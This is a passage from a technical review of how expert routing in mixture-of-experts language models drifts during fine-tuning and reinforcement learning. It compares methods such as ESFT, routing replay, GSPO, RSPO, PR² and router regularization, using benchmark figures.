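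In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, this agreement fell from about 0.73 to 0.40 during fine-tuning. Agreement is 1 by definition before any training, so the 0.73 must have been measured after roughly a quarter of the top experts had already changed. By the end, 60% had changed. This is a large change because the top expert is usually the hardest to displace. The drop also occurred across five runs with different learning rates.

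Routing changed far less in a second model, which had the same architecture but a different pretraining method. During pretraining, Wang, Xue and colleagues had added a penalty that tied groups of experts to recognizable features of a series, such as its seasonality or trend. Even when they fine-tuned without the penalty, agreement fell only from about 0.90 to 0.84. How much routing drifts therefore seems to depend partly on how the model learned to route, as well as on the new data.

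The numbers shouldn't be applied to language models, because the forecasting models are tiny, with about 62 million parameters, and process stretches of sales figures, which are very different from words. But the result does show that an ordinary router can change most of its top choices during fine-tuning on a single new dataset.

### The lack of evidence from large models

The models trained further in these studies have at most about 7 billion parameters, while current mixture-of-experts models can have over a trillion. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) appears to fill this gap. It reports routing drift in nine large mixture-of-experts models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, after fine-tuning on code, then mathematics, then medical questions. The average divergence between the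 old and new router probabilities ranges from 0.31 to 0.51, and the models with more drift generally lost more of their coding ability.

These figures deserve little weight. The paper has a single author and lists no specific funding, yet it reports fine-tuning models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and doesn't describe the hardware. It also reports fine-tuning ten closed models, including Claude Fable 5, without explaining how someone outside the companies could do this. It cites a general textbook on reinforcement learning to support the statement that fine-tuning changes which experts a model selects. It advises against freezing routers but reports no experiment comparing frozen routers with trainable ones.

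No one has repeated Thérien and colleagues' comparison on a much larger model, so there is no good evidence on whether the early layers of such a model would also change the most.

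## What happens when only the experts relevant to a task are tuned?

Most of the training described so far updated every expert, including those that the new data rarely reached. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, proposed training only the experts that a task already uses heavily and freezing everything else. In their tests at DeepSeek, this method nearly matched full fine-tuning on new tasks and did less damage to the model's other abilities. They also say it preserves expert specialization, but they did not measure how the tuned models route tokens.

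### How the method picks experts

Expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT) begins by running a sample of the task's training data through the model. The sample is 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in all. In each layer, every routed expert then gets a relevance score. ESFT-Gate scores an expert by the average weight that the router gives it, counting zero for tokens that don't select it. ESFT-Token uses the expert's share of all selections:

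rₑ = (number of tokens with e in Sₜ) / (kN)

This score is the usage frequency divided by *k*, so the scores in a layer add up to one. ESFT selects experts from the highest score down until their combined score reaches a threshold *p*, which the researchers set to 0.1 for ESFT-Gate and 0.2 for ESFT-Token. Training updates only these experts and leaves the router, attention, embeddings, shared experts and remaining routed experts frozen.

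Suppose the highest token shares in a layer are 0.08, 0.07, 0.06 and 0.05, and *p* is 0.2. The first two experts add up to 0.15 and the third brings the total to 0.21, so ESFT trains those three experts.

The tests used DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts, so an expert with a share of 0.08 processes 48% of the tokens. If the load were even, ESFT-Token would need 13 experts to reach its threshold. The actual average per layer ranged from 2 to 15 experts, depending on the task and the scoring method. Most tasks needed the fewest experts in the middle layers.

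At a threshold of 0.2, nearly four-fifths of the expert selections on the task's own data go to frozen experts. The tokens routed to the largest number of trainable experts were often central to the task, such as numerals in mathematics problems and "plaintiff" and "defendant" in legal cases.

### Whether each task has its own experts

ESFT relies on the model already sending different tasks to largely different experts before tuning. Wang, Chen and colleagues drew two samples from each of six tasks and listed each sample's six most relevant experts in each layer. Two samples of the same task shared nearly all six experts, while samples of different tasks shared almost none. Two random sets of six would share 0.56 experts on average, so the overlap between different tasks was close to chance.

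Similar tasks use more of the same experts. *MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) lists the 16 most used of OLMoE's 64 experts in each layer for ten datasets. Two programming datasets had a Jaccard index of 0.83, meaning they shared about 14 or 15 of the 16 experts. A programming dataset and Wikipedia text had an index of 0.13, close to the 0.14 expected if the experts were picked at random. An expert tuned for one programming task is therefore likely to process other code too.

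The score used to rank experts can also matter. In OLMoE, ranking by token count and ranking by total router weight gave almost the same top quarter, with a Jaccard index of 0.98. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B the index was only 0.65, so about 3 of the 16 top-ranked experts differed. Manzoni suggests that this model often selects experts with very little weight, which raises their counts without giving them much influence on the output.

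*HELLoRA* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and Manzoni both report that expert usage is skewed within layers but looks fairly even across the whole model. Both attribute the evenness to load balancing during pretraining, but the way the whole-model figures are added up can explain it. Each total combines the usage of experts that have the same number in different layers but are otherwise unrelated. Adding up *L* unrelated layers shrinks the relative spread of the totals by a factor of √L, which is 4.0 for OLMoE's 16 layers and 4.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE's 24. Manzoni measured exactly these two ratios. The skew within each layer is still real, and ESFT uses it.

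### Results on DeepSeek-V2-Lite

Wang, Chen and colleagues tuned the model separately for mathematics, code and four narrower tasks: turning spoken-style commands into structured data, summarizing customer service calls, predicting legal judgments and translating Cherokee. They compared ESFT with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices. They also tested general abilities on seven benchmarks.

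| Method | Average on the new tasks | Average on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| ESFT-Token | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| ESFT-Gate | 50.2 | 60.6 |

ESFT-Token scored within 1.6 points of full fine-tuning while training 1.4 billion parameters instead of 15.7 billion. Most of the improvement came on the narrow tasks. ESFT-Gate, for example, raised the score on structured commands from 16.8 to 78.6. On the two code benchmarks, no method did much better than the original model. ESFT stayed ahead of LoRA on mathematics even when the researchers made the LoRA matrices much larger, so LoRA's lower score wasn't due only to its small number of trainable parameters.

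In these runs, half the training data came from general alignment data the model had already seen, included to limit forgetting. ESFT did better without this data. When trained only on new-task data, its two versions averaged 62.3 and 62.2 on the general benchmarks, almost the same as before tuning. Full fine-tuning averaged 58.5 and LoRA 55.0. ESFT also lost less than a point on mathematics and code after tuning on the four narrow tasks, while full fine-tuning lost 9 points and LoRA lost 12.

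Some of this advantage may come from smaller updates. ESFT's learning rate was a third of full fine-tuning's and a tenth of LoRA's. The researchers chose each rate through a search, so the comparison is reasonable for someone choosing a method. But it doesn't isolate the effect of freezing most of the model, since a lower learning rate alone can reduce forgetting.

Wang, Chen and colleagues also started ESFT from a checkpoint they had already trained on an alignment dataset that excluded mathematics and code. Any rerouting caused by that stage had happened before ESFT began, so the results don't show how routing changes when a base model is turned into an assistant.

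### Whether ESFT preserves routing

Wang, Chen and colleagues say that ESFT maintains and even enhances expert specialization, but none of their experiments measures routes after tuning. The overlap between tasks, the number of relevant experts per layer and the check on sample size all describe routing before tuning. Their evidence for preserved specialization is therefore the benchmark scores, which a model can keep while many of its routes change.

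ESFT lets tokens go to any expert during and after training. The routers are frozen, but routes can still change in every mixture-of-experts layer after the first, because the tuned experts alter the hidden states.

Tuning only the experts relevant to a task should affect nearly every token in that task's data. With a threshold of 0.2 and six experts per token, a token passes through at least 1.2 tuned experts per layer on average, or about 31 over the model's 26 mixture-of-experts layers. Text from an unrelated task would reach the tuned experts much less often, so its hidden states and routes should change less. This would fit ESFT's good scores on general benchmarks, but no one has tested the prediction.

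The closest evidence comes from Wang, Li and Li's experiments with frozen routers, where training only the experts still shifted expert usage. They trained adapters on the experts in general rather than on a chosen few, so ESFT may well cause a smaller shift.

If routes do move, the experts that ESFT picked at the start may not remain the most used. Manzoni's method also picks its experts once, which the paper lists as a limitation. *DR-LoRA* (2026) instead keeps a running average of the router weight each expert receives during training. Because a heavily used expert may have little left to learn, it multiplies this average by a score based on the gradients. Experts with higher combined scores get larger adapters.

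*Router Sensitivity Under Lightweight Fine-Tuning Identifies Prunable Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) uses routing changes to find relevant experts. The method briefly fine-tunes the model and measures how the router changes for each expert. It then discards the tuned model and uses the measurements to decide which experts to remove. This requires a trainable router, so ESFT, which freezes the router, could use such a measurement only as a separate first step.

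### How much the choice of experts matters

Most of ESFT's improvement doesn't depend on picking the right experts. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen experts in each layer, the task average fell by 2.8 points for ESFT-Token and 4.4 for ESFT-Gate. The resulting averages, 46.6 and 45.8, were still well above the original model's 33.6 and slightly above LoRA's. Over half the loss came from Cherokee translation. Training only the shared experts, and no routed experts, gave an average of 47.4.

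Two later studies tested the choice more thoroughly, using LoRA on selected experts instead of updating their full weights. Both also trained adapters on attention and the router, so unlike ESFT, neither froze routing. Their experiments on OLMoE used the same school mathematics dataset (GSM8K), adapter size, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

| Experts with adapters in each layer | Accuracy, Manzoni | Accuracy, Wei and colleagues |
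|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 30.4% | 26.4% |
| 16 most used | 30.4% | 29.7% |
| 8 most used | 29.1% | 29.5% |
| 8 chosen at random | 27.0% | 27.1% |
| 8 least used | not tested | 25.9% |

When only eight experts have adapters, choosing the most used ones beats choosing at random by 2 points in one study and 2.4 in the other, with both studies averaging over several runs. Usage therefore helps identify which experts are worth training.

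Studies disagree about the benefit of leaving experts out. Wei and colleagues conclude that selection improves accuracy because it avoids noisy updates to rarely used experts. But their advantage over ordinary LoRA depends on a LoRA baseline of 26.4%, which is 4 points below Manzoni's. One known difference is that Wei and colleagues used batches twice as large, so their model received half as many updates. The safer conclusion is that training only the most used quarter of experts can match training all of them. Manzoni found this on OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE across three tasks, with average differences below one percentage point and 70 to 73% fewer trainable parameters.

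Manzoni also raises the hypothesis that rarely used experts add noise. Results varied less between runs in five of the six comparisons when only the most used experts had adapters. A direct test would add a few rarely used experts to the selected set and compare it with a set of the same size that has no rarely used experts.

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement came regardless of which experts they trained, and the choice of experts accounted for only the last few points. Their OLMoE model solved just 1.7% of the problems before tuning, so even training adapters on attention, the router and the eight least used experts raised its score by 24 points.

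Another of their tests is closer to ESFT. With adapters only on the eight most used experts, accuracy was 26.5%. Adding router adapters raised it to 28.0%, and adding attention adapters as well raised it to 29.5%. The extra accuracy came from training parts of the network that can change routing more directly than the experts can. When Wang, Chen and colleagues also trained the shared experts, router, attention and embeddings, the task average similarly rose, from 49.4 to 50.8, but the general average fell from 61.5 to 60.3.

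Leaving most experts frozen doesn't protect every ability. After Wei and colleagues tuned OLMoE on mathematics, it refused 58.4% of harmful requests, down from 66.8%. They say the drop isn't specific to their method, since earlier work found that fine-tuning can weaken safety training. They don't report the same test for ordinary LoRA, so it isn't clear whether selecting experts made the drop smaller or larger.

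### Choosing experts for a language

The most used experts aren't necessarily the most specialized, because some experts are busy on almost any text. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, tried to account for this when adapting models to a language. In early and late layers, their method, RISE, favours experts that the language uses more than other languages do:

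specificity = (usage frequency in the target language) / (average usage frequency over all languages)

An expert that processes 6% of Bengali tokens and an average of 2% across languages has a specificity of 3, while one that processes 20% of Bengali tokens and an average of 20% across languages has a specificity of only 1, although it receives more Bengali tokens. RISE also somewhat favors heavily used experts, so that it doesn't pick experts that receive hardly any tokens. In the middle layers, where routing is more similar across languages, it chooses experts with similar usage in every language. Like ESFT, it freezes everything outside the selected experts, including the router.

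The researchers trained two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Phi-3.5-MoE, on Bengali and tested them on questions about short passages. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how well an answer's words match the correct ones. The random, most-used and RISE selections each had 128 experts in Qwen and 16 in Phi.

| Experts trained | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Bengali F1 | Phi-3.5-MoE, Bengali F1 |
|---|---|---|
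| None | 51.5 | 36.0 |
| Random | 53.5 | 41.9 |
| Most used | 52.7 | 49.5 |
| ESFT | 51.8 | 45.4 |
| RISE | 54.2 | 46.9 |

No selection method was best on both models. Tuning random experts worked better than ESFT on Qwen3, and tuning the most used experts worked better than RISE on Phi. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two on Qwen3 could be due to chance.

The larger gains on Phi probably reflect more than knowledge of Bengali. Training its most used experts on Bengali raised the Bengali score by 13.5 points and the Korean score by 14.8, although the training data contained no Korean. The model may have learned to give short answers copied from a passage, which would help in any language.

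In a separate comparison, Deng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RA-MoE*, found that RISE did slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, logic and general knowledge in six languages. It raised the overall average from 29.0 to 29.6 on OLMoE and from 52.1 to 52.8 on Qwen1.5-MoE. Their own method deliberately changes the routes when a model can solve a problem in English but not in another language. It trains the router probabilities in the middle layers to resemble those for the English version. This method reached 31.0 and 54.6, so on these tasks, moving routes closer to the English ones helped more than choosing which experts to train.

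### A less favourable comparison

He and colleagues compared ESFT with ordinary fine-tuning in twelve combinations of model and training data, covering mathematics and common-sense reasoning. ESFT had a lower average score in ten of them. Most of the differences were about a point or less, but ESFT was 3.6 points behind on Qwen3-30B-A3B after training on difficult reasoning problems, and 3.8 points behind on OLMoE after common-sense training.

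These results may not apply to the original ESFT method. He and colleagues describe ESFT as training the router, as ordinary fine-tuning does, but Wang, Chen and colleagues froze it. *ExpertWeave* (2025), which presents a system for running many ESFT-tuned versions of one model, also describes the method as freezing everything except the selected experts. He and colleagues also reimplemented ESFT and used the same learning rate for every method, while the original study tuned the rate for each one.

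The version of ESFT they describe did little to prevent forgetting. After common-sense training, OLMoE's average mathematics score fell from 17.8 to 11.7 with ESFT and to 11.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. If their code did train the router, that could partly explain why their result differs from the original study's, but the original study also used a different model and different tasks.

He and colleagues also argue that ESFT wrongly treats rarely used experts as trivial. To show that these experts matter, they removed the 16 least used of the 64 experts in each layer of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which lowered its average mathematics score from 79.7 to 69.4. But ESFT freezes rarely used experts rather than removing them, so the model can still use them. The removal test would count against ESFT only if those experts needed tuning for the task.

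## How does reinforcement learning shift routing?

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself. It routes each answer once when generating it and again when training on it. Differences between these two sets of routes can make training collapse, so researchers have studied them closely. They have much less evidence on how much the finished model's routes differ from the base model's, which matters more to anyone relying on a description of what an expert does.

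### Three meanings of router drift

Papers on reinforcement learning use "router drift" and similar terms for three different changes:

| Change | What is compared | Bearing on expert descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software mismatch | The same weights, run on the software that generates text and on the software that trains | None, apart from adding noise to measurements |
| Policy lag | The model that wrote an answer and the model a few updates later | Little |
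| Lasting drift | The base model and the model after training | Direct |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often inference and training software select different experts for the same text. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference program SGLang, then ran the same text through the training program Megatron. On average across layers, the two programs selected different experts for about 10% of tokens. For 94% of tokens, the experts differed in at least one of the model's 48 layers.

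Policy lag (the "policy" is the model being trained) arises because developers usually generate a large batch of answers and split it across several updates. After the first update, the remaining answers come from a slightly outdated model. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that asynchronous systems add to the lag because they keep generating answers while training continues.

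### Why changed routes destabilize training

Most of the methods below build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates several answers to each prompt, and each answer gets an advantage *A*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the advantage is 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the others. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the other answers less likely.

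To correct for policy lag, GRPO weights each token yₜ by an importance ratio:

wₜ = (probability of yₜ under the current policy) / (probability of yₜ under the policy that wrote it)

It also limits how much this ratio can affect an update. Each token contributes the smaller of wₜA and clip(wₜ)A, where clip keeps the ratio within a fixed range, such as 0.8 to 1.27.

A changed route can move the ratio a long way in one step. Suppose a different expert raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, or lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1:

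| Advantage | Ratio of 4 | Ratio of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Contributes 1.27, a constant, so the token has no gradient | Contributes 0.25, so the token has a quarter of its normal weight |
| −1 | Contributes −4, so the token has four times its normal weight | Contributes −0.8, a constant, so the token has no gradient |

The limit on the probability ratio removes some tokens from training. But if a token in a bad answer has become more likely, the limit doesn't cap its weight. Ratios also vary in dense models, but without the sudden jumps caused by switching experts. An answer can contain thousands of tokens, each involving dozens of routing decisions, so even rare jumps can add a lot of noise to an update.

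### The Qwen team's 10% figure

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) was an early report that GRPO did not converge properly on mixture-of-experts models, and it attributed this to changes in routing. It found that after each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts selected for the same response were different.

They give this figure in a single sentence, without a breakdown by layer or training stage. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results in *PR²* that allow a rough check. They trained the same base model with GRPO, splitting each batch into two updates, and compared recorded routes with those the current router would choose. At the last step, 76.9% of routes were unchanged, 19.6% had one new expert out of eight, and the remaining 3.5% had two or more. So between 3% and 6% of the selected experts changed, depending on how many changed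 in the last group.

The Qwen figure is therefore plausible as an order of magnitude but may be high for other training runs. It also isn't comparable with the 10% that Ma and colleagues found for software mismatch, because their figure includes every route in which at least one of the eight experts changed. If only one expert changed in each of those routes, software mismatch would affect about 1.3% of selected experts.

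Routing changes from each update can't be added up to estimate lasting drift. If each update permanently replaced 10% of the remaining original expert choices, fewer than half would be left after seven updates. It seems more likely that many of the same near-ties between experts' router scores flip back and forth.

### Averaging the ratio over a response

The Qwen team's solution, group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole response:

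s = exp[(1/T) Σₜ ln wₜ]

Here *T* is the number of tokens. If one token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 4 and the others have a ratio of 1, *s* is only 1.0014. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that this averaging is why the method can train mixture-of-experts models without controlling their routes.

GSPO also uses much tighter clipping limits, so averaging is only part of the explanation. In the Qwen experiments, the ratio could rise only 0.0004 above 1 before clipping. A correct response with a ratio of 1.0014 would therefore drop out of the update, while an incorrect one would keep a weight close to 1. GSPO clipped about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO and still learned faster. It tolerates route changes partly by discarding many responses, and it does not constrain the router.

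### Replaying recorded routes

Before GSPO, the Qwen team used routing replay. They recorded the experts that the old policy selected for each token, then made the current policy use the same experts when calculating the importance ratio. Both probabilities in the ratio then come from the same experts, although the experts' weights may have changed. Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that GRPO needed replay to converge normally, but they dropped replay in favour of GSPO because replay takes extra memory and communication and may limit what the model can learn.

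Rollout routing replay (R3), Ma and colleagues' method, records which experts the router selects in the software that generates the answers, so it also deals with mismatch between that software and the training software. The training software uses the recorded experts but calculates their weights from its own router logits. The router can therefore keep learning how much weight to give each recorded expert, but it can't select different ones during the update.

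In Qwen3-30B-A3B, R3 reduced the KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities from 0.0015 to 0.00075, close to the 0.00064 of a dense 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. If the dense model is a fair baseline, different routes caused nearly nine-tenths of the mismatch above that baseline. With R3, about a tenth as many tokens had very different probabilities in the two programs. Ma and colleagues report that R3 prevented training from collapsing and gave better results than GSPO.

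A smaller mismatch doesn't always improve learning. *Relax* (2026) tested the same model on two training systems. R3 reduced the mismatch in log-probabilities by about 38% on both, but rewards followed the same path with and without it, apparently because the runs were already stable enough. R3 increased the time per step by 32% on one system and 1.9% on the other.

Replay does not always help. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, tried it on a model with 385 million parameters that routes each token to one of eight experts. Neither reusing the old expert choices nor copying the old router logits made training stable enough. Copying the logits also prevents the router from learning. Results from such a small model, with one expert per token, may not carry over to Qwen3.

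Researchers also disagree about which experts an update should train. Ma and colleagues argue that it should train the experts that produced the answer, because training others adds noise. Jin and colleagues prove that replaying the recorded route can bias the gradient relative to the current policy's own routing. If the current router would select an expert that isn't in the recorded route, replay gives that expert no direct gradient from the token.

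The proof is sound, but it shows only that a bias can exist, not that it is large. Some bias may be worth accepting if replay removes enough noise. This trade-off should get worse the longer a batch stays in use, because the current router moves further from the recorded routes.

### Predicting the next routes

Predictive routing replay (PR²), proposed by Dong and colleagues, tries to keep the recorded routes from going out of date. It adds a small predictor to each router, which starts at zero and learns to anticipate how the router will change:

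1. While the model writes an answer, the predictor adjusts the router logits, and the model uses and records the experts with the highest adjusted scores.
2. During the updates, the model replays these experts with the predictor switched off.
3. After the first update, the predictor trains to match the updated router's probabilities. The improved predictor takes effect in the next batch.

The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics and averaged its accuracy over four sets of competition problems:

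| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with routing replay | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34.7% | 35.8% | 37.6% | 46.8% |
| 4 | 30.6% | 36.5% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| 8 | 30.3% | 33.2% | 33.7% | 41.9% |

PR² also kept the recorded routes closer to the current ones. With two updates per batch, the share of routes that matched exactly was 76.9% for GRPO, 88.8% for ordinary replay and 91.5% for PR².

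Better matching alone doesn't seem to explain the higher accuracy. Going from GRPO to ordinary replay raised the share of matching routes by 12 points but accuracy by only 3. Going from replay to PR² raised accuracy by 9 points, even though matching rose by less than 3. PR²'s accuracy improvement over replay was much smaller on other models, at 1.2 to 3.4 points on Moonlight and less than 1 point on OLMoE.

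Dong and colleagues attribute the improvement to training experts that the router is about to start using. The predictor may instead help by varying which experts the model uses during generation. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this deliberately in *Expert-Space Exploration in MoE Reinforcement Learning*. They kept each token's highest-scoring experts, added random noise to the choice of the rest, and replayed the resulting routes during training. This raised Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base's average accuracy on mathematics by 3.2 points over GRPO. Comparing PR² with random route changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

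### Reweighting tokens and dropping responses

Router-shift policy optimization (RSPO), from Zhang, Wu and colleagues, lets routes change but gives less weight to tokens whose router scores have moved. For each expert that the old policy selected, it compares the router's old and new probabilities, *p* and *p′*:

γ = exp(−average of |ln p′ − ln p| over the selected experts and layers)

If the probabilities have typically halved or doubled, γ is 0.5, and the token gets half its usual weight. γ has a minimum value so that no token loses almost all its influence. Minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, while 0.2 slowed learning.

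Like KL divergence, γ barely changes when the router swaps one expert for another with a nearly equal score, so RSPO can miss some of the route changes that make training unstable.

RSPO's measured benefit is small. Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 77.1% on five mathematics benchmarks after RSPO, compared with 76.4% after either GSPO or GMPO, a similar method that also averages ratios over the response. The model scored 74.2% before training and fell to 71.5% after GRPO. Scores on one of the benchmarks move in steps of 2.5 points, and a single step accounts for most of RSPO's lead over GMPO.

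Router Drift Control (RDC) instead removes whole responses. For each response, Jin and colleagues compare each expert's share of selections during generation with its share under the current policy. They calculate the total variation distance between the two distributions in each layer, then average it over layers. Among responses of similar length, they drop the 8% with the highest average distance and route the rest with the current router.

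This score is based on usage totals, so it can miss cases where tokens swap experts. It may still work as a warning sign if responses with many changed routes usually have different totals too.

Jin and colleagues combined RDC with truncated importance sampling (TIS), which corrects for differences in token probabilities but caps the correction. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B and recorded the best accuracy during each run. The table averages their results for the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations:

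| Training setting | GRPO | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with TIS and RDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update per batch | 71.5% | 70.2% | 75.7% | 75.5% |
| 4 updates per batch | 56.5% | 63.9% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| 16 updates per batch | 46.7% | 54.9% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Asynchronous | 57.1% | 60.9% | 59.9% | 65.4% |

RDC made no difference with one update per batch but helped more as the answers became more outdated, which fits the idea that it deals with policy lag. The combined method's advantage over R3 is harder to interpret because R3 ran without TIS. In the run with 16 updates per batch, TIS alone beat R3 by 12 points, so TIS accounted for much of that advantage.

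The experiment also lacks a comparison that drops 8% of responses at random, or drops those whose token probabilities changed most, so it isn't clear that routing is the best way to choose which responses to remove. The model generated answers at 8-bit precision but trained at 16-bit, which probably increased the software mismatch.

### Steadier updates can still add up to lasting drift

All these methods use a recent policy as their reference. After each batch, the updated model writes new answers, and its routes become the new reference. Suppose expert 2's router logit for a token is 0.1 higher than expert 3's, and each batch reduces the gap by 0.002. The token goes to expert 2 for about fifty batches, then switches to expert 3. From then on, replay would keep it on expert 3.

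Routing replay and R3 may slow lasting drift in routing, because experts outside the recorded route get no direct gradient from a token. PR² is designed to follow the router as it changes, so it could speed up this drift. GSPO doesn't constrain routing. RSPO and RDC reduce the influence of tokens or responses whose routing has recently changed, but they don't move the router back towards the base model.

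Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that the share of tokens whose routing matched the previous policy's rose steadily during RSPO training. Later updates therefore rerouted fewer tokens, but many small changes in the same direction could still move the model's routing far from where it started.

Many reinforcement learning methods also penalize the model for moving too far from a fixed reference model. The penalty usually applies to output token probabilities, so it limits routing drift only indirectly. The model can change its routes without being penalized if its outputs stay similar.

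### Does reinforcement learning change routers more than experts?

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, provide some evidence on lasting change. They trained Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Instruct, which can process sound, to reason about audio recordings. Reinforcement learning ran in two stages, with about 39,000 examples in the first and 29,000 in the second. After each stage, they measured how much each component's weights had changed:

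relative change = ‖W_after − W_before‖ / ‖W_before‖

The norm ‖W‖ is the overall size of a component's weights, so the measure expresses the change as a fraction of the original size.

| Stage and layer | Router | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, layer 0 | 0.03% | 0.11% |
| Stage 1, layer 45 | 0.18% | 0.06% |
| Stage 2, layer 0 | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| Stage 2, layer 47 | 0.16% | 0.05% |

Reinforcement learning changed the router about three times as much as the experts, in relative terms, in the top layers, but in the lowest layer it changed the experts about four times as much as the router. He, Li and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches the model new routes and leaves the knowledge in its experts largely intact.

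Dividing by the original size is a reasonable way to compare components of different sizes, but it doesn't make the effects of the changes comparable. Common optimizers rescale gradients, so they tend to move all weights by similar amounts. If an optimizer moves a typical router weight of 0.01 and a typical expert weight of 0.03 by 0.00002 each, the relative changes are 0.2% and 0.07%. A threefold difference can therefore arise just because one component has smaller weights. Weight sizes could explain the reversal between the bottom and top layers only if they also varied with depth, and the study doesn't report whether they do.

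The experts also differed in how much they changed. Every token can train the router, but each trains only 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. In the upper layers, many experts barely changed while a few changed moderately. For the experts used most in these audio tasks, the gap between their change and the router's was probably smaller than the expert average suggests.

He, Li and colleagues compared weights, not routes. They also found that the hidden states changed direction, with a cosine distance of about 0.061 in the last layer after the first stage. For vectors of equal length, that is a change of about 35% of their length, while the router's weights changed by less than 0.2%. In the earlier equation, the effect of the changed hidden states (W Δh) could easily be larger than the effect of the changed router weights (ΔW h). But much of the hidden-state change may lie in directions that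 the router ignores, so we can't tell from these numbers which effect is larger. The results do show that small changes in weights can go with large changes in what the network computes.

The results therefore don't establish that reinforcement learning changes routing more than it changes the experts themselves. Two experiments would test this more directly. One would run the same recorded text through the model from before and after training and count the routing choices that changed. The other would put the trained routers into the original model and measure how much of the improvement remained.

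The depth pattern also differs from that in continual pretraining, where Thérien and colleagues found the most rerouting in the earliest layers. The results may not conflict, because Thérien and colleagues compared routes while the audio study compared weights. The audio model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison leaves out any earlier drift from the base model.

In the text models Zhou and colleagues studied, neuron rankings changed little after supervised fine-tuning, but longer reinforcement learning could have a larger effect.

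### How much can re-routing alone achieve?

If reinforcement learning works mainly by changing routes, training only the routers should produce much of the benefit. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this idea in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*. They measured the gain from training a router while every expert stays frozen, but did not use reinforcement learning.

They first looked for better routes in Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each token in a correct solution to a mathematics problem, they tried 32 random alternatives to the last layer's route, drawn from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, and checked which of the 33 routes gave the solution's next token the highest probability. On the hardest 7% of tokens, the model's own route gave the next token an average probability of 40%, and the best route gave it 61%. The model's own route was the best of the 33 0.8% of the time.

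This makes the router look worse than it is. A random route would rank first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time, while the model's own route ranked in the top ten 37% of the time. The alternatives are random variations on the model's choice, so the best and worst results will mostly come from them. Picking the best route also requires the next token, which isn't available to the router.

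Yoon and colleagues then trained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. When one of the sampled routes gave a difficult token a higher probability than the current route did, training raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered the scores of those found only in the current one. At test time, the model selected experts as usual, without searching for better routes.

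The update made both Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b slightly more likely to solve competition problems within a given number of attempts. The researchers describe the gains as small and present them as evidence that better routes exist, not as a practical training method. On a fixed set of solutions, the average probability that Qwen gave to the correct next token rose only from about 89.6% to 89.8%, based on their results for easy, medium and hard tokens.

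Training all the routers could achieve more than training one. Router-only training worked well for labelling abusive comments in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, but that task needs only a short label, and the model may already have had most of the required knowledge. Reinforcement learning on hard mathematics with every expert frozen would be a better test of whether changing the routing alone can improve reasoning.

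## Can routing be held in place during fine-tuning, and does that help?

Freezing the router only partly holds routing in place, because the hidden states reaching it still change. Developers can also penalize changes in the router's output, bias the choice of experts, or force tokens to follow recorded routes, as routing replay does in reinforcement learning. Models fine-tuned with these methods often score better, but it is harder to show that steadier routing is the reason.

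### Gentle limits on the router

Lee and colleagues compared four ways to keep a router near its base version without freezing it. The simplest, Router-L2, penalizes the squared distance between the router's weights and their original values. The second penalizes changes in the router's logits, and the third penalizes changes in its probabilities. The fourth, Router Prior Bias, adds a bias to the logits during training.

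All except Router-L2 need a target. For each training example, the researchers average the frozen base router's probabilities over the question, and separately over the answer. If πₑ is the average for expert *e*, Router Prior Bias adds β times the following bias to that expert's logit, where β sets the strength:

bₑ = ln πₑ − (mean of ln π over all experts in the layer)

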